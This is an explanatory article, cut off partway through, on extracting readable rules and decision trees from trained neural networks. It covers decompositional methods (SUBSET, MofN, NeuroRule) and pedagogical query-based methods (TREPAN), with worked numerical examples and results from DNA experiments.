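# Decompositional and pedagogical rule extraction from neural networks, from the 1990s to transformers

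## What does it mean to extract rules from a trained neural network?

Rule extraction means translating a trained neural network into a description that a person can read. The description may be a list of if-then rules, a decision tree or a finite automaton, which is a machine with finitely many states that reads a string one symbol at a time and accepts or rejects it. A neural network stores what it learns from examples as numbers, thousands of them in the 1990s and far more today, and a person who looks over those numbers can tell almost nothing about how the network reaches its answers.

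In *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) reviewed 89 papers and dated the earliest rule-extraction method to 1988. Many of the papers come from the 1990s. The field then shrank, perhaps because interest in neural networks did, but it has revived in recent years. In *Symbols and Neurons* (July 2026), Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano reviewed 273 studies that use symbols to explain or constrain deep networks, and found that rule sets and decision trees were still the most common form of explanation.

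Much later work builds on Craven's (1996) doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, which defines the task as using a trained network and its training data to produce a description that people can understand and that closely approximates the network's behaviour. The description has to match the network even where the network is wrong.

### From one unit to a network

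A feed-forward network is a stack of layers of simple units, and numbers pass through it in one direction. They enter at the input layer, one for each feature of the case at hand (1 for "has a fever", say, and 0 for "has none"). Every unit above the input layer multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a further number of its own, the bias θ:

net = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + θ

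It then squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The usual function for this in the 1990s was the logistic, an S-shaped curve or "sigmoid":

activation = 1 / (1 + e^(−net))

A large positive total gives an activation near 1, a large negative total gives one near 0, and a total of zero gives 0.5. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs are close to the right answers on the examples.

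Craven has an example small enough to work by hand. A single output unit receives five yes/no inputs, x1 to x5, with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9. The network's answer is "yes" when the total is above zero. Suppose that x1 and x2 are true and x5 is false. Then x1 and x2 contribute 10, the bias takes away 9, and the total stands at 1 before x3 and x4 have had any say. The most that x3 can do is add 4, and x4 has a weight of zero. So the total lies between 1 and 5, the answer is "yes" in every case, and this rule holds:

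IF x1 AND x2 AND NOT x5 THEN yes

Without the last condition, the rule would not guarantee a "yes", because x5 could lower the total to −3. Two more rules hold for the same kind of reason: x1 AND x3 AND NOT x5, and x1 AND x2 AND x3. Together, the three rules cover all 8 inputs, out of 32 possible, for which the network outputs "yes". A logistic unit with the same weights would output 0.73 when the total is 1, and the rules stay the same if any output above 0.5 counts as "yes".

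If a network takes yes/no inputs and gives one of a fixed set of answers, an exact set of rules always exists, because the possible inputs are finite and one rule per input would cover them all. But thirty yes/no inputs allow more than a billion combinations, and a rule set of about that size would be no easier to read than the network's weights.

A unit like this can only draw a straight boundary through its inputs. To get curved or broken boundaries, designers place one or more hidden layers between the inputs and the output. The hidden units combine the raw inputs into new features, which the output unit then uses. This makes the network harder to interpret, because the effect of one input may now depend on the values of several others and may even change direction. The hidden units also don't correspond neatly to concepts a person would recognise. Networks often learn distributed representations,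 in which a pattern across many hidden units represents one meaningful feature and each hidden unit takes part in several patterns.

### Rules, M-of-N rules and trees

The three rules above are conjunctive rules: each joins its conditions with AND, and the rule fires only if all of them hold. They also repeat themselves. All three require x1, and each then asks for a different pair out of x2, x3 and NOT x5. An M-of-N rule, which fires when at least M of N listed conditions are true, captures the lot in one line:

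IF x1 AND at least 2 of {x2, x3, NOT x5} THEN yes

This works because x2, x3 and x5 have weights of the same size. The unit adds up evidence, so when several pieces of evidence have equal weight, only their number matters. M-of-N rules therefore suit neural networks rather well.

A decision tree expresses the same knowledge as a series of questions. The first question, at the root, is whether x1 is true. If it is false, the answer is "no". If it is true, the tree tests x2 and then x3. The answer is "yes" if both are true and "no" if neither is. If only one is true, the tree also tests x5. With one feature per question, this tree needs six questions, but two are enough if a question can be an M-of-N test. Trees can also handle measured quantities by comparing them with a threshold, as in "cholesterol above 200".

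### Why people wanted the rules

Around 1990, people usually pictured an intelligent program as an expert system, which reasons from if-then rules written by people. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, could show a doctor which rules had led to its diagnosis. Baron (1994), in *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, describes the technical and psychological difficulties that engineers had in drawing knowledge out of human experts, and the hope that a network trained on past cases could ease them. But networks could not explain their conclusions as expert systems could. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, open by warning that without some means of explanation, trained networks might never realise their full potential.

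Craven gives further reasons for extracting rules. Users have to trust a medical diagnosis system, so they want to validate it by seeing how it reaches its decisions. In science, a network may learn a relationship in the data that nobody had noticed, but nobody can use that relationship while it is hidden in the weights. Some researchers also used networks to refine existing rules. They encoded an expert's incomplete rules in the starting weights and trained the network on real cases. They then needed to extract the improved rules in readable form, which led Towell and Shavlik to develop the MofN algorithm.

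Craven argues for extracting a readable model from a network, rather than learning a decision tree directly from the data, because networks generalise better to new cases than tree and rule learners do on some problems. He cites several comparisons from around 1990 that found this, but concedes that the argument depends on the problem because no learning method is best everywhere. The argument also applies mainly to people who want a good model of the data. Somebody who has to check a network already in use needs a description of that network, even if a tree learned from the data would be a good model.

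Stephen Gallant's "connectionist expert system" of 1988 was an early attempt at rule extraction. In Baron's account, the units of this medical network stood for symptoms, diseases and treatments, and each could be true (+1), false (−1) or unknown (0). The network could reach a conclusion from incomplete information, because a unit's answer was settled once its known inputs outweighed the most that its unknown inputs could contribute. To justify a conclusion, the program added the supporting inputs to a rule, largest weight first, until the total weight used exceeded the total left over. With weights of 5, 3, 2 and 1, the rule would need two conditions, since one would fall short (5 against 6) and two would be enough (8 against 3). Doctors judged the resulting rules "reasonable", but this is weak evidence that the network followed them, since a rule can sound reasonable without describing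 what the network does. Gallant presented the system as an aid to knowledge engineers, who would still have to remove irrelevant rules.

Also in 1988, and also for medical diagnosis, Saito and Nakano tested candidate rules by running the network. They switched on the inputs that a rule required, left the rest off, and checked the network's output. Then they switched on the inputs that the rule forbade and checked again. If the network predicted the rule's class the first time but not the second, they accepted the rule. Testing every candidate is impractical because each feature can be required, forbidden or left out of the rule, so twenty yes/no features allow about 3.5 billion conjunctions. Saito and Nakano therefore capped the number of conditions and considered only combinations that occurred in the training data. Craven points out that the cap can lead the method to accept a rule that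 is too general and therefore false, for example when the network outputs "yes" only if three particular inputs are all off, but the cap allows two negative conditions. In 1991, Fu instead searched for rules at each hidden and output unit separately.

### The 1995 taxonomy

By the mid-1990s there were many more methods, and they differed in so many ways that they were hard to compare. Andrews and colleagues proposed a scheme with five dimensions, which researchers still call the ADT taxonomy after its creators' initials.

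The first criterion is the expressive power of the rules. Conjunctive and M-of-N rules are among the simplest. Other methods produce conditions on weighted sums of inputs, fuzzy rules with words such as "high" and "low" that can hold to a degree, or rules in first-order logic, which can refer to objects and the relations between them. Algorithmic complexity describes how the computation needed for extraction grows with the size of the problem. Polynomial growth may be manageable, but exponential growth soon makes extraction impractical. Quality covers the measures defined in the next part.

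Portability is the extent to which a method works across kinds of network and ways of training. Some methods have low portability because they require special training. Blasig's 1994 method, for example, added a penalty during training that pushed every weight towards −6, 0 or 6, so that each unit could be translated directly into a rule. Craven objects that a network trained this way generalises differently from an ordinary one, so if the ordinary network was the better model for the problem, it remains unexplained.

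Most later writers sort methods by translucency, the degree to which a method examines the network's internals. A decompositional method derives rules from individual units and their weights, then combines them. In another of Craven's small examples, an output unit fires if any of three hidden units does. The first hidden unit fires if x1 and x2 are true, the second if x2, x3 and x4 are, and the third if x5 is. Substituting the hidden rules into the output rule gives a rule that uses only the inputs: (x1 AND x2) OR (x2 AND x3 AND x4) OR x5. A pedagogical method learns rules from the network's outputs on chosen inputs, using the network only as an oracle to query. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced one such method, TREPAN, which grows a tree from the answers. Eclectic methods query the network but also use some of its internals.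 In the 1995 definition, quoted in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018), knowledge of the architecture or weights serves "to complement a symbolic learning algorithm".

These categories overlap, as Thrun's validity interval analysis (1995) shows. It checks a proposed rule by working out the range of activations that each unit could take if the rule's conditions held, passing these ranges forwards and backwards through the weights. Its rules connect inputs directly to outputs, so Craven classes it as "global", his counterpart to pedagogical. *X-TREPAN* (2015) also calls it pedagogical. Yet it needs every weight in the network, which no black-box method does, and it fits the definition of "eclectic" that El Mekkaoui and colleagues give. Translucency is better thought of as a scale, and *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) describes it as a spectrum.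 El Mekkaoui and colleagues object that a method's place on this scale doesn't show what technique it uses. They add a dimension that separates, for example, methods that search for rules and test them from methods that train a readable model.

In *Truth will come to light*, Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998) extended the taxonomy, which had grown out of work on feed-forward networks and if-then rules, to cover recurrent networks and forms of explanation other than rules. Recurrent networks carry information from one step of a sequence to the next, and researchers had begun to extract automata from them. Tickle and colleagues also called for a consistent theory to underpin what had been, in their words, "a disparate collection of empirical results".

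### Faithful is one thing, accurate another

The taxonomy lists four measures of quality, two of which are easy to confuse. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the extracted description gives the correct answer, whatever the network answers. Fidelity is the share of inputs, from a stated distribution, on which the extracted description and the network agree.

In a hypothetical clinic with ten patients, everyone with a rash is ill and nobody else is. But the network has learned to respond to fever, through an accident of its training data. Rule A is "IF fever THEN ill" and Rule B is "IF rash THEN ill".

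| Patients | Fever | Rash | Truth | Network | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | yes | yes | ill | ill | ill | ill |
| 4–5 | no | yes | ill | healthy | healthy | ill |
| 6–7 | yes | no | healthy | ill | ill | healthy |
| 8–10 | no | no | healthy | healthy | healthy | healthy |

Rule A has perfect fidelity because it agrees with the network on all ten patients, but its accuracy is poor because it is right about only six. Rule B is right about all ten and agrees with the network on six. A clinic would much rather diagnose with Rule B, but it describes the network incorrectly, and a doctor who read it and then relied on the network would misdiagnose patients 4 to 7. Rule A exposes the network's fault. An extraction method can easily produce a rule like Rule B if it learns from the data's original labels instead of the network's answers.

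The stated distribution also matters because the scores depend on which inputs are tested. On a ward where fever and rash always occur together, the two rules would give identical answers and both would score 100 per cent on both measures. No one could tell from the scores that one rule describes a different mechanism from the network's.

Consistency is the extent to which rules extracted after separate training runs give the same answers. Suppose the clinic retrains its network from different starting weights, and the new network relies on the rash. A flawless extraction method would return Rule A for the first network and Rule B for the second, yet the two rules agree on only six patients in ten. Low consistency may therefore come from differences between the networks rather than a flaw in the extraction method.

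Comprehensibility is how easily a person can read and use the description. Researchers usually approximate it by size, counting the rules and the conditions in each. The three conjunctive rules for Craven's five-input unit have nine conditions, while the M-of-N version has four. Counting is easy and catches the worst cases, but a short rule can still baffle the cardiologist who has to use it. Researchers rarely test comprehensibility directly on readers, and Stan and colleagues found few studies with human subjects in the literature up to mid-2025. Some authors also report completeness, the share of inputs that the rules cover.

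### Craven's four requirements

Craven listed four requirements for an extraction algorithm. Its descriptions should be comprehensible to experts in the relevant field and have high fidelity to the network. The algorithm should be scalable to networks with many inputs, units and weights, and general enough to need no special training or particular architecture. He left accuracy off the list, although he measured it in his experiments. The omission makes sense when the goal is to describe a network that may itself be wrong.

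The four criteria conflict with each other. A hard problem may have no description that is both short and faithful, and Craven wanted users to be able to control the trade-off in such cases, which none of the earlier methods he reviewed allowed. He also noticed that the most general methods tended to scale worst. Validity interval analysis requires little of a network beyond continuous, monotonically increasing activation functions, but it lacked an efficient search and often produced rules that were too specific. Alexander and Mozer's method, published the same year, could search large spaces of M-of-N rules quickly, but only for sigmoid units with discrete inputs, and it assumed that each hidden unit was meaningful by itself.

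## How do decompositional methods turn units and weights into rules?

For each hidden and output unit, a decompositional method finds the combinations of incoming signals that are certain to switch the unit on. Each combination becomes a rule about that unit. The method then substitutes the hidden units' rules into the output rules, as in Craven's example, or keeps them as named intermediate steps.

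Most of these methods treat every unit as fully on (1) or fully off (0), so each link contributes either its full weight or nothing. Because no activation is negative, a positive weight can only help switch on the receiving unit, and a negative weight can only hinder it. The sign of each weight therefore determines whether a rule could usefully require that input or forbid it, which cuts the possible conjunctions for twenty yes/no inputs from 3.5 billion to about a million.

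### Searching for sets of links

The oldest approach looks for sets of links whose weights are enough to switch a unit on, regardless of the inputs on its other links. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, call this the subset method. They treat the bias as a threshold that the weighted sum must exceed, so a bias of 9 in their notation is the same as adding −9 to the sum.

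Take a unit A with that bias and four inputs. B, C and D have weights of +5, and E has a weight of −5. One positive link is too weak by itself. Two of them give 10, which passes the threshold by 1, but E could then take 5 away, so the rule must also forbid E. All three give 15, and 10 would remain even with E on, so E no longer matters. The search ends with four rules:

- IF B AND C AND NOT E THEN A
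- IF B AND D AND NOT E THEN A
- IF C AND D AND NOT E THEN A
- IF B AND C AND D THEN A

A simple search also finds "B AND C AND D AND NOT E", and discards it as a special case of the last rule. All four rules amount to one M-of-N rule:

IF at least 3 of {B, C, D, NOT E} THEN A

Towell and Shavlik put Saito and Nakano's 1988 method in this family, although Saito and Nakano looked for rules linking the network's inputs directly to its outputs because they had no names for the hidden units in between. *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets* (Fu, 1991) introduced the KT algorithm, which handles networks with one or more layers. The algorithm produces confirming rules, which establish a conclusion, and disconfirming rules, which exclude it. Fu tried it on detecting wind shear with infrared sensors.

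Towell and Shavlik wrote their own version, SUBSET, for comparison. At each unit, it first finds sets of positive links whose total weight exceeds the bias. For each set, it then searches the negative links for the smallest groups that could cancel the surplus. In the example, {B, C} has a surplus of 1, which E alone can cancel. The finished rule requires every input in the positive set to be on and at least one input in each cancelling group to be off.

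A unit with n links has 2ⁿ subsets, so the search soon becomes too slow. A faster search would not always help, because the answer itself can be too long. Suppose that a unit has twenty inputs of equal weight and fires when at least ten are on. Every set of ten inputs is then sufficient and no smaller set is, so the number of conjunctive rules is

20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756

and each has ten conditions. A single M-of-N rule, "at least 10 of these 20", covers them all.

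Every practical version therefore limits the search. Saito and Nakano capped rules at four conditions and still extracted more than 400 rules for one of their network's 23 output units. Towell and Shavlik disliked such a cap because some rules in their biological problems needed many conditions, and even the lowest safe cap could have meant examining over 100,000 sets. They instead limited how many sets SUBSET keeps at each unit, choosing limits that gave about 300 rules per network. They noted that matching the network more closely would generally take many more rules.

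### From KBANN to MofN

Towell and Shavlik noticed that SUBSET's long lists of rules often contained implicit M-of-N patterns, as the four rules for unit A do. Their MofN algorithm searches for such patterns directly. They designed it for networks that KBANN, another of their programs, builds from an initial set of rules.

Suppose an expert supplies these rules: A holds if B and C do; B holds if H is false; B also holds if G is true and F is false; C holds if I and J are true. KBANN creates a unit for each of A, B and C, and two more units for the alternative ways of establishing B. It places heavy weights on the links that correspond to the rules, and sets the biases so that the untrained network gives the same answers as the rules. Then it adds many links with low weights, in case the expert overlooked something. Ordinary training on classified examples adjusts all the weights and biases.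 Because the hidden units begin with names and meanings, the trained network is much easier to translate back into rules.

MofN assumes that the links into a unit fall into groups whose members are interchangeable. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik illustrate its six steps with a unit Z that has a bias of 10.9 and seven incoming links. The links from A, C and F have weights of about 6, and the other four have weights of about 1.

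MofN first clusters the unit's links by weight. Each link starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm keeps merging the two closest clusters until no pair is within 0.25 of each other. It then replaces each weight with the average of its cluster, so the unit now has three links of weight 6.1 and four of weight 1.1.

The third step eliminates clusters that make no difference. The four light links can contribute at most 4.4. With one heavy link they reach 10.5, just short of the bias, while two heavy links exceed it by themselves with 12.2. The light links never affect whether the unit turns on, so MofN removes them. For most units, which are less clear-cut, the algorithm runs the training examples through the network, leaves out one cluster at a time, and drops any cluster whose absence never changes whether the unit is on.

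Averaging and elimination can shift the point where a unit switches on, and the altered network may make many more mistakes than the original. The fourth step corrects this by freezing the weights and retraining only the biases, using a steeper activation curve that pushes units closer to on or off. This step makes no important difference to Z.

The fifth step writes the unit as a rule with weights: Z holds if 6.1 times the number of true inputs among A, C and F is more than 10.9. The sixth step removes the arithmetic where possible, which gives "IF at least 2 of {A, C, F} THEN Z". A unit with two clusters of weights may need several rules. Towell and Shavlik describe a unit with a bias of 10, four inputs of weight 5.1 (B, C, D and E) and three of weight 3.5 (X, Y and Z). It fires if at least two of the first four inputs are true (10.2), if one of the first four and two of the other three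 are true (12.1), or if X, Y and Z are all true (10.5). If a unit would need more than five such rules, MofN keeps the weights.

SUBSET's running time grows exponentially with the number of links into a unit, whereas MofN's grows roughly with the cube of that number. MofN's running time can't be stated exactly because the method includes a round of retraining, but this round is fairly quick because few links remain and only the biases can change.

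However, the retraining can lower fidelity. It is meant to bring the error rate back down, so it pulls the rules towards the right answers on the training examples, whether or not the original network gave those answers.

### What the DNA experiments found

Towell and Shavlik tested the methods on two problems from molecular biology, for which they had both textbook rules and classified examples. DNA is a chain of bases of four kinds, written A, G, T and C. A promoter is a short stretch of DNA where a protein binds to start reading a gene. The promoter task used 53 promoters and 53 other stretches, each 57 bases long, with four yes/no inputs per base, or 228 in all. The textbook rules required exact matches with typical sequences. They rejected all 106 examples, so they were right half the time. The other task was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the DNA that a cell keeps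 when it makes a protein and the DNA that it cuts out. The textbook rules classified 61 per cent of these examples correctly, again mostly by finding no junction.

On promoters, the MofN rules were about as accurate as the networks they came from and significantly more accurate than SUBSET's rules. They were also more accurate than two programs that don't use a network: C4.5, which learns decision trees from examples and turns them into rules, and EITHER, which edits the expert's rules directly. Alexander and Mozer, in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, put Towell and Shavlik's accuracy on new promoter examples at 93 to 96 per cent. On splice junctions, the MofN rules, the networks and C4.5 did not differ significantly in accuracy, and SUBSET's rules were much less accurate.

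The rule sets also differed greatly in size. SUBSET produced an average of 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for promoters, and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions for splice junctions. MofN extracted nine rules from a promoter network with about 3,000 links. When Towell and Shavlik tightened SUBSET's limits until its promoter rules would fit in a printed table, the resulting few dozen rules classified only 75 per cent of new examples correctly.

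Biologists could learn from the nine rules because they omit a group of textbook rules about the twist of the DNA helix, which the trained network had learned to ignore. EITHER dropped the same group without using a neural network. This suggests that the data did not support the group and that its omission was not an accident of extraction.

Towell and Shavlik also measured fidelity on the training examples, and separated the cases that the network got right from those it got wrong.

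| Task | Method | Agreement with the network | When the network is right | When the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splice junctions | SUBSET | 86% | 87% | 38% |
| Splice junctions | MofN | 93% | 95% | 31% |
| Promoters | SUBSET | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Promoters | MofN | 99% | 98% | 10% |

At least one promoter figure must be slightly off, perhaps through rounding, because an average of 98 and 10 cannot be 99. The last column matters most to somebody looking for a network's faults. The promoter task has only two possible answers, so when the MofN rules disagreed with a mistaken network, they were right. They corrected nine in ten of the network's mistakes, so a reader of the rules would not have seen those mistakes, as with Rule B in the clinic example. The column is based on few cases because the networks made few errors on their training examples, but the pattern is the same for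 both tasks and both methods.

In some tests the rules were more accurate than the network on new examples. Towell and Shavlik attribute this to overfitting, in which a network learns accidental details of its training examples along with the general pattern. Extraction, they argue, discards some of those details. They had found a similar advantage on promoters in earlier work, but it disappeared when they changed the training to reduce overfitting, because the networks improved and the rules stayed much the same. This is good evidence for their explanation, but it also means that the rules left out part of what the earlier networks did.

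Towell and Shavlik also used an artificial test, the MONK's problems, so that they could start from rules with known faults. The problems involve 432 imaginary figures, each described by six features such as head shape and jacket colour. In the second problem, a figure belongs to the class if exactly two features have their first value. Expressing this takes 15 conjunctive rules with six conditions each, or a single rule with two M-of-N parts (at least two, and not at least three). They damaged the correct rules in various ways, built networks from the damaged versions, and counted how many training examples it took before the network, the MofN rules and the SUBSET rules classified all 432 figures correctly. In all but one of the cases they plotted, the MofN rules needed fewer examples than the network. SUBSET was erratic, and once failed completely on the simpler first problem, which the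 network could reliably learn from half the figures. For seven of the fifteen damaged versions of the second problem, the network could not learn even its training examples, and extraction then rarely recovered the concept.

These results favour MofN partly because the problems suit it. "Exactly two of six" is an M-of-N concept by construction. Promoters probably are too, because the binding protein needs enough points of contact but no particular one. Towell and Shavlik concede this and call for tests on a wider range of data. The tasks were also small. *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* (2025) describes the extraction methods of the 1990s as developed for relatively small datasets, such as Iris.

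### How readable is a rule with weights?

Most of the nine promoter rules kept their weights. One of them holds when 3.0 times the number of matches with a group of four bases, plus 1.8 times the number of matches with two other bases, is more than 10. A reader can work out by hand that this requires all four bases in the group, or three of them and at least one of the other two. Other rules have three or four terms, some of them negative. Towell and Shavlik admit that the list is "somewhat murky", although far clearer than 3,000 links, and point out that biologists already use similar tables of weights.

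Alexander and Mozer doubt that such rules are completely symbolic, and they propose a way to get a pure M-of-N rule from every unit. A unit with k inputs could match any of 2k × 3^(k−1) such expressions, which is 393,660 for ten inputs and over 46 billion for twenty. The method doesn't have to check them all, because the best candidate for a rule of the form "at least n of m" always uses the m inputs with the largest weights, ignoring sign. For each candidate, the method builds an ideal set of weights, or template, in which those m weights have the same size p and all the others are zero. It sets the bias to match n and picks the p that brings the template as close as possible to the real weights. It then keeps the nearest template. When inputs are coded as −1 and +1, ten inputs need only 30 templates and twenty need 110.

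On promoters, this gave one short rule, which is true if at least five of a list of bases are in place. The rule classified 87.6 per cent of new examples correctly, against 94.2 per cent for the network it came from, so it lost a good part of what the network had learned. On two other datasets, the rules were about as accurate as the networks. Rules that predicted the party of members of the US Congress from their votes scored 95.9 per cent against the network's 95.7, and rules for breast cancer diagnosis scored 95.2 against 95.8.

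### Pruning the network first

MofN needs a network built from existing rules, which are often unavailable. Rudy Setiono and Huan Liu started from an ordinary network with random initial weights, removed most of its links, and extracted rules from what was left. In *NeuroRule*, Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995) apply this method to databases and work through one example in full.

The example uses an artificial database of people's age, salary, sales commission and six other attributes. Group A contains people under 40 who earn between 50,000 and 100,000, people in their forties or fifties who earn between 75,000 and 125,000, and people 60 or over who earn between 25,000 and 75,000. Everyone else is in Group B. The network received 1,000 slightly noisy examples but not this definition. It had 87 inputs, including a constant for the bias, four hidden units and two outputs. The paper reports 386 links,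 but these figures give 356.

The training penalises large weights, so that unneeded ones shrink towards zero. Pruning then uses a bound on how much each link can affect the output. The path from an input through a hidden unit to an output has two weights, w and v. Removing the input link changes the output unit's total by at most |v × w|, and since the logistic curve is never steeper than 1/4, it changes the output by at most a quarter of that. If training has brought every output to within η₁ of its target of 0 or 1, |v × w| is no more than 4η₂ for every output, and η₁ + η₂ is less than 0.5, the network will still answer correctly without the link. This guarantee covers only one removal, but the algorithm removes every link that qualifies, or the least important one if none does, then retrains the network and repeats the process. It stops when accuracy falls below a chosen level, which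 was 90 per cent here. The pruned network had seventeen links, seven inputs and three hidden units.

Even so small a network is hard to read, because each hidden activation can lie anywhere between −1 and 1 (these hidden units use a different S-shaped curve from the logistic). The next stage groups the activations. It goes through the training examples in order and puts each activation in an existing group if one is close enough, or starts a new group if not. Then it replaces every activation with its group's average and checks that the network is still accurate. If it isn't, the algorithm starts again with narrower groups. In the example, the three hidden units ended up with three, two and three values. That makes only 18 combinations, few enough to list with the network's output for Group A:

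| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 at −1 | Unit 3 at 0.24 | Unit 3 at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Five combinations lead to Group A, and three rules cover them. One is "unit 2 at 0 and unit 3 at −1". The algorithm then works out which inputs produce each of these values. Unit 2 is at 0 when salary is below 100,000 and age is below 40. Unit 3 is at −1 when there is no commission, or when salary is at least 25,000 and age is at least 60. Substituting these conditions gives two rules. One covers people under 40 who earn less than 100,000 and get no commission. The other requires people to be both under 40 and at least 60, which is impossible, so the algorithm discards it. After the algorithm does the same with the other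 two original rules, four rules remain in total. In this database, only people who earn 75,000 or more get no commission. Given that fact, the four rules are exactly equivalent to the hidden definition of Group A.

C4.5 produced eight rules for Group A on the same data and did not recover the definition. But the comparison was not quite even, because Lu and colleagues had divided salaries into bands of 25,000 and ages into bands of ten years before training. Every boundary in the definition was therefore also a boundary between two bands. C4.5 evidently had to find its boundaries in the raw numbers, since its rules contain cut-offs such as 98,469.

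For a harder definition that also involved education, the method gave five rules. On 10,000 test cases, two of the rules were always right about the people they assigned to Group A, while the least accurate was right for 78 per cent of them. Across eight definitions, the pruned networks were more accurate than C4.5 on three, less accurate on four and equally accurate on one. *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction* (Setiono and Liu, 1995) likewise found extracted rules comparable with decision trees in accuracy and size.

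Sometimes a hidden unit keeps too many inputs to describe, even after pruning. In *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting*, Setiono (1997) trains a new small network to predict which of its few values the unit will take. He prunes that network too, and repeats the process until every hidden unit has few enough inputs. He reports reasonably compact and accurate rules for problems from molecular biology and signal processing.

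All these rules describe the pruned network. Lu and colleagues mention that their networks were more accurate before pruning, so the pruned and original networks sometimes gave different answers. The accuracy figures do not show how often this happened.

### Two assumptions

MofN and SUBSET assume that a trained network's units are always nearly on or nearly off, and that training leaves the units' meanings more or less intact. Towell and Shavlik say that their trained networks supported both assumptions.

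Extracted rules can be wrong if units are only partly on. Suppose an output unit has a bias of 9 and two links of weight 5, and the hidden units behind those links both have an activation of 0.8. An extraction method that treats both as fully on calculates a total of 10, but the real total is 8, so the output unit stays off. Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991), in *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, examined when units are close to fully on or off. They added hidden units to a network for recognizing splice junctions because the textbook rules lacked some of the concepts the task requires. Each added unit started with random weights near zero and was connected to a stretch of 20 bases. After training, units that came from rules were almost always close to on or off. The added units were less reliably so, and some reached that state only when their activation curve was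 made progressively steeper during training.

Lu and colleagues' table shows that two values can be too few to describe a hidden unit. Their third hidden unit has a middle value of 0.24. When unit 1 is −1 and unit 2 is 0, this value leads to Group A, as −1 does. When unit 1 is 0 and unit 2 is still 0, it leads to Group B, as 1 does. Treating 0.24 as either "on" or "off" would therefore give the wrong group in one of these cases. Discretisation avoids this error by allowing a unit as many values as are needed for accuracy, but this creates more combinations to list.

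If a unit's meaning changes during training, a rule can describe exactly when the unit fires and still carry a misleading name. Towell and Shavlik found the meanings in their networks "usually quite stable", but they judged this by inspection, and they cite an argument by Richard Sutton that it may not be true in general. They also say that if the expert's rules lack a concept the task needs, training will change an existing unit to represent it, and the unit's old name will no longer fit. Adding spare hidden units makes this less likely, but those units have no names. In the splice-junction study, Towell and colleagues could only label them by the stretch of DNA they covered. The rules for these units were short and fairly consistent. Of the twenty conditions in a typical set, fourteen appeared in most of the other training runs.

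The units in an ordinary network have no initial meanings to preserve. Thrun objects that when a network's representation is distributed, single hidden units typically do not represent clear logical entities. Towell and Shavlik accept this limit and restrict MofN to networks built with KBANN.

### The links that the rules leave out

Even when both assumptions hold, the rules can fail because of links too weak to appear in them. In the four-input example, B and C are on, E is off, and unit A passes its threshold by 1. Now give A thirty more inputs, each with a weight of −0.05. Each seems too weak to include in a rule, but if all thirty are on, they subtract 1.5 and A switches off, although the rule still predicts that it is on. Weak positive links can also switch on a unit that no rule covers.

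Towell and Shavlik give this as the general cause of disagreement between extracted rules and a network, and warn that only an exact copy of each unit and its links would rule out such disagreement. KBANN networks are especially prone to it because KBANN deliberately adds many weak links. In the MONK's experiments, accidental correlations among these links led networks that classified every training example correctly to misclassify other examples. MofN's rules did better because they left these links out.

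## How do pedagogical methods learn rules by querying the network?

A pedagogical method learns only from the network's outputs, so it does not matter whether the hidden units are fully or partly active, or whether they represent concepts we can name. There is also no need to choose which weak connections to ignore, because every output already includes their combined effect.

Saito and Nakano also ran the network in 1988, but only to test candidate rules from a very large list. In *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1994) treated extraction as a learning problem instead of a search, with the network's function as the concept to learn. An ordinary learner is limited to the labelled examples already collected, but here the network can label any input immediately, so the learner can choose the inputs and get as many examples as it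 needs. They described algorithms for conjunctive and M-of-N rules and found these algorithms more efficient than conventional searches.

### From regions to single inputs

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) described several kinds of query that a learner can put to an oracle. A membership query consists of one complete input, and the oracle returns its class. A subset query describes a region of inputs, and the oracle reports whether all of them belong to a given class. The 1994 rule learner used subset queries, each of which amounts to testing a rule.

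Subset queries can turn a single example into a general rule. In Craven's five-input unit from earlier, the weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and the bias is −9. When x1, x2 and x4 are true and the other two inputs are false, the total is 1, so the answer is "yes". A rule that lists all five values is valid but covers only this one input. Without the conditions on x3 and x4, the total still cannot fall below 1, so the oracle confirms the wider rule. The oracle rejects removing any other condition, so the result is again "IF x1 AND x2 AND NOT x5 THEN yes".

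For a single unit, answering such a query takes one sum, with every unspecified input set to its least helpful value. This doesn't work with hidden layers, because a value of x3 that is unhelpful for one hidden unit may be helpful for another. Thrun's validity interval analysis could serve as the oracle, but the resulting rules would often be too specific.

Partly for this reason, Craven and Shavlik used membership queries in TREPAN. A membership query takes one run of the network and works with almost any kind of model. They also replaced rule lists with trees. Craven explains that as a list of rules grows, it becomes harder to find inputs that no rule covers. A tree gives every input a class from the start, so the algorithm only has to find where the tree and the network disagree.

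### Growing the tree

TREPAN, which stands for "trees parroting networks", first runs all the training examples through the network and replaces their original labels with the network's predictions.

Ordinary tree learners run short of data as they go deeper. With 273 patients, four even splits leave about 17 in each branch, and a question chosen from so few may reflect chance. TREPAN therefore generates more inputs and has the network label them. In the 1995 experiments, it considered at least 1,000 inputs before choosing each question.

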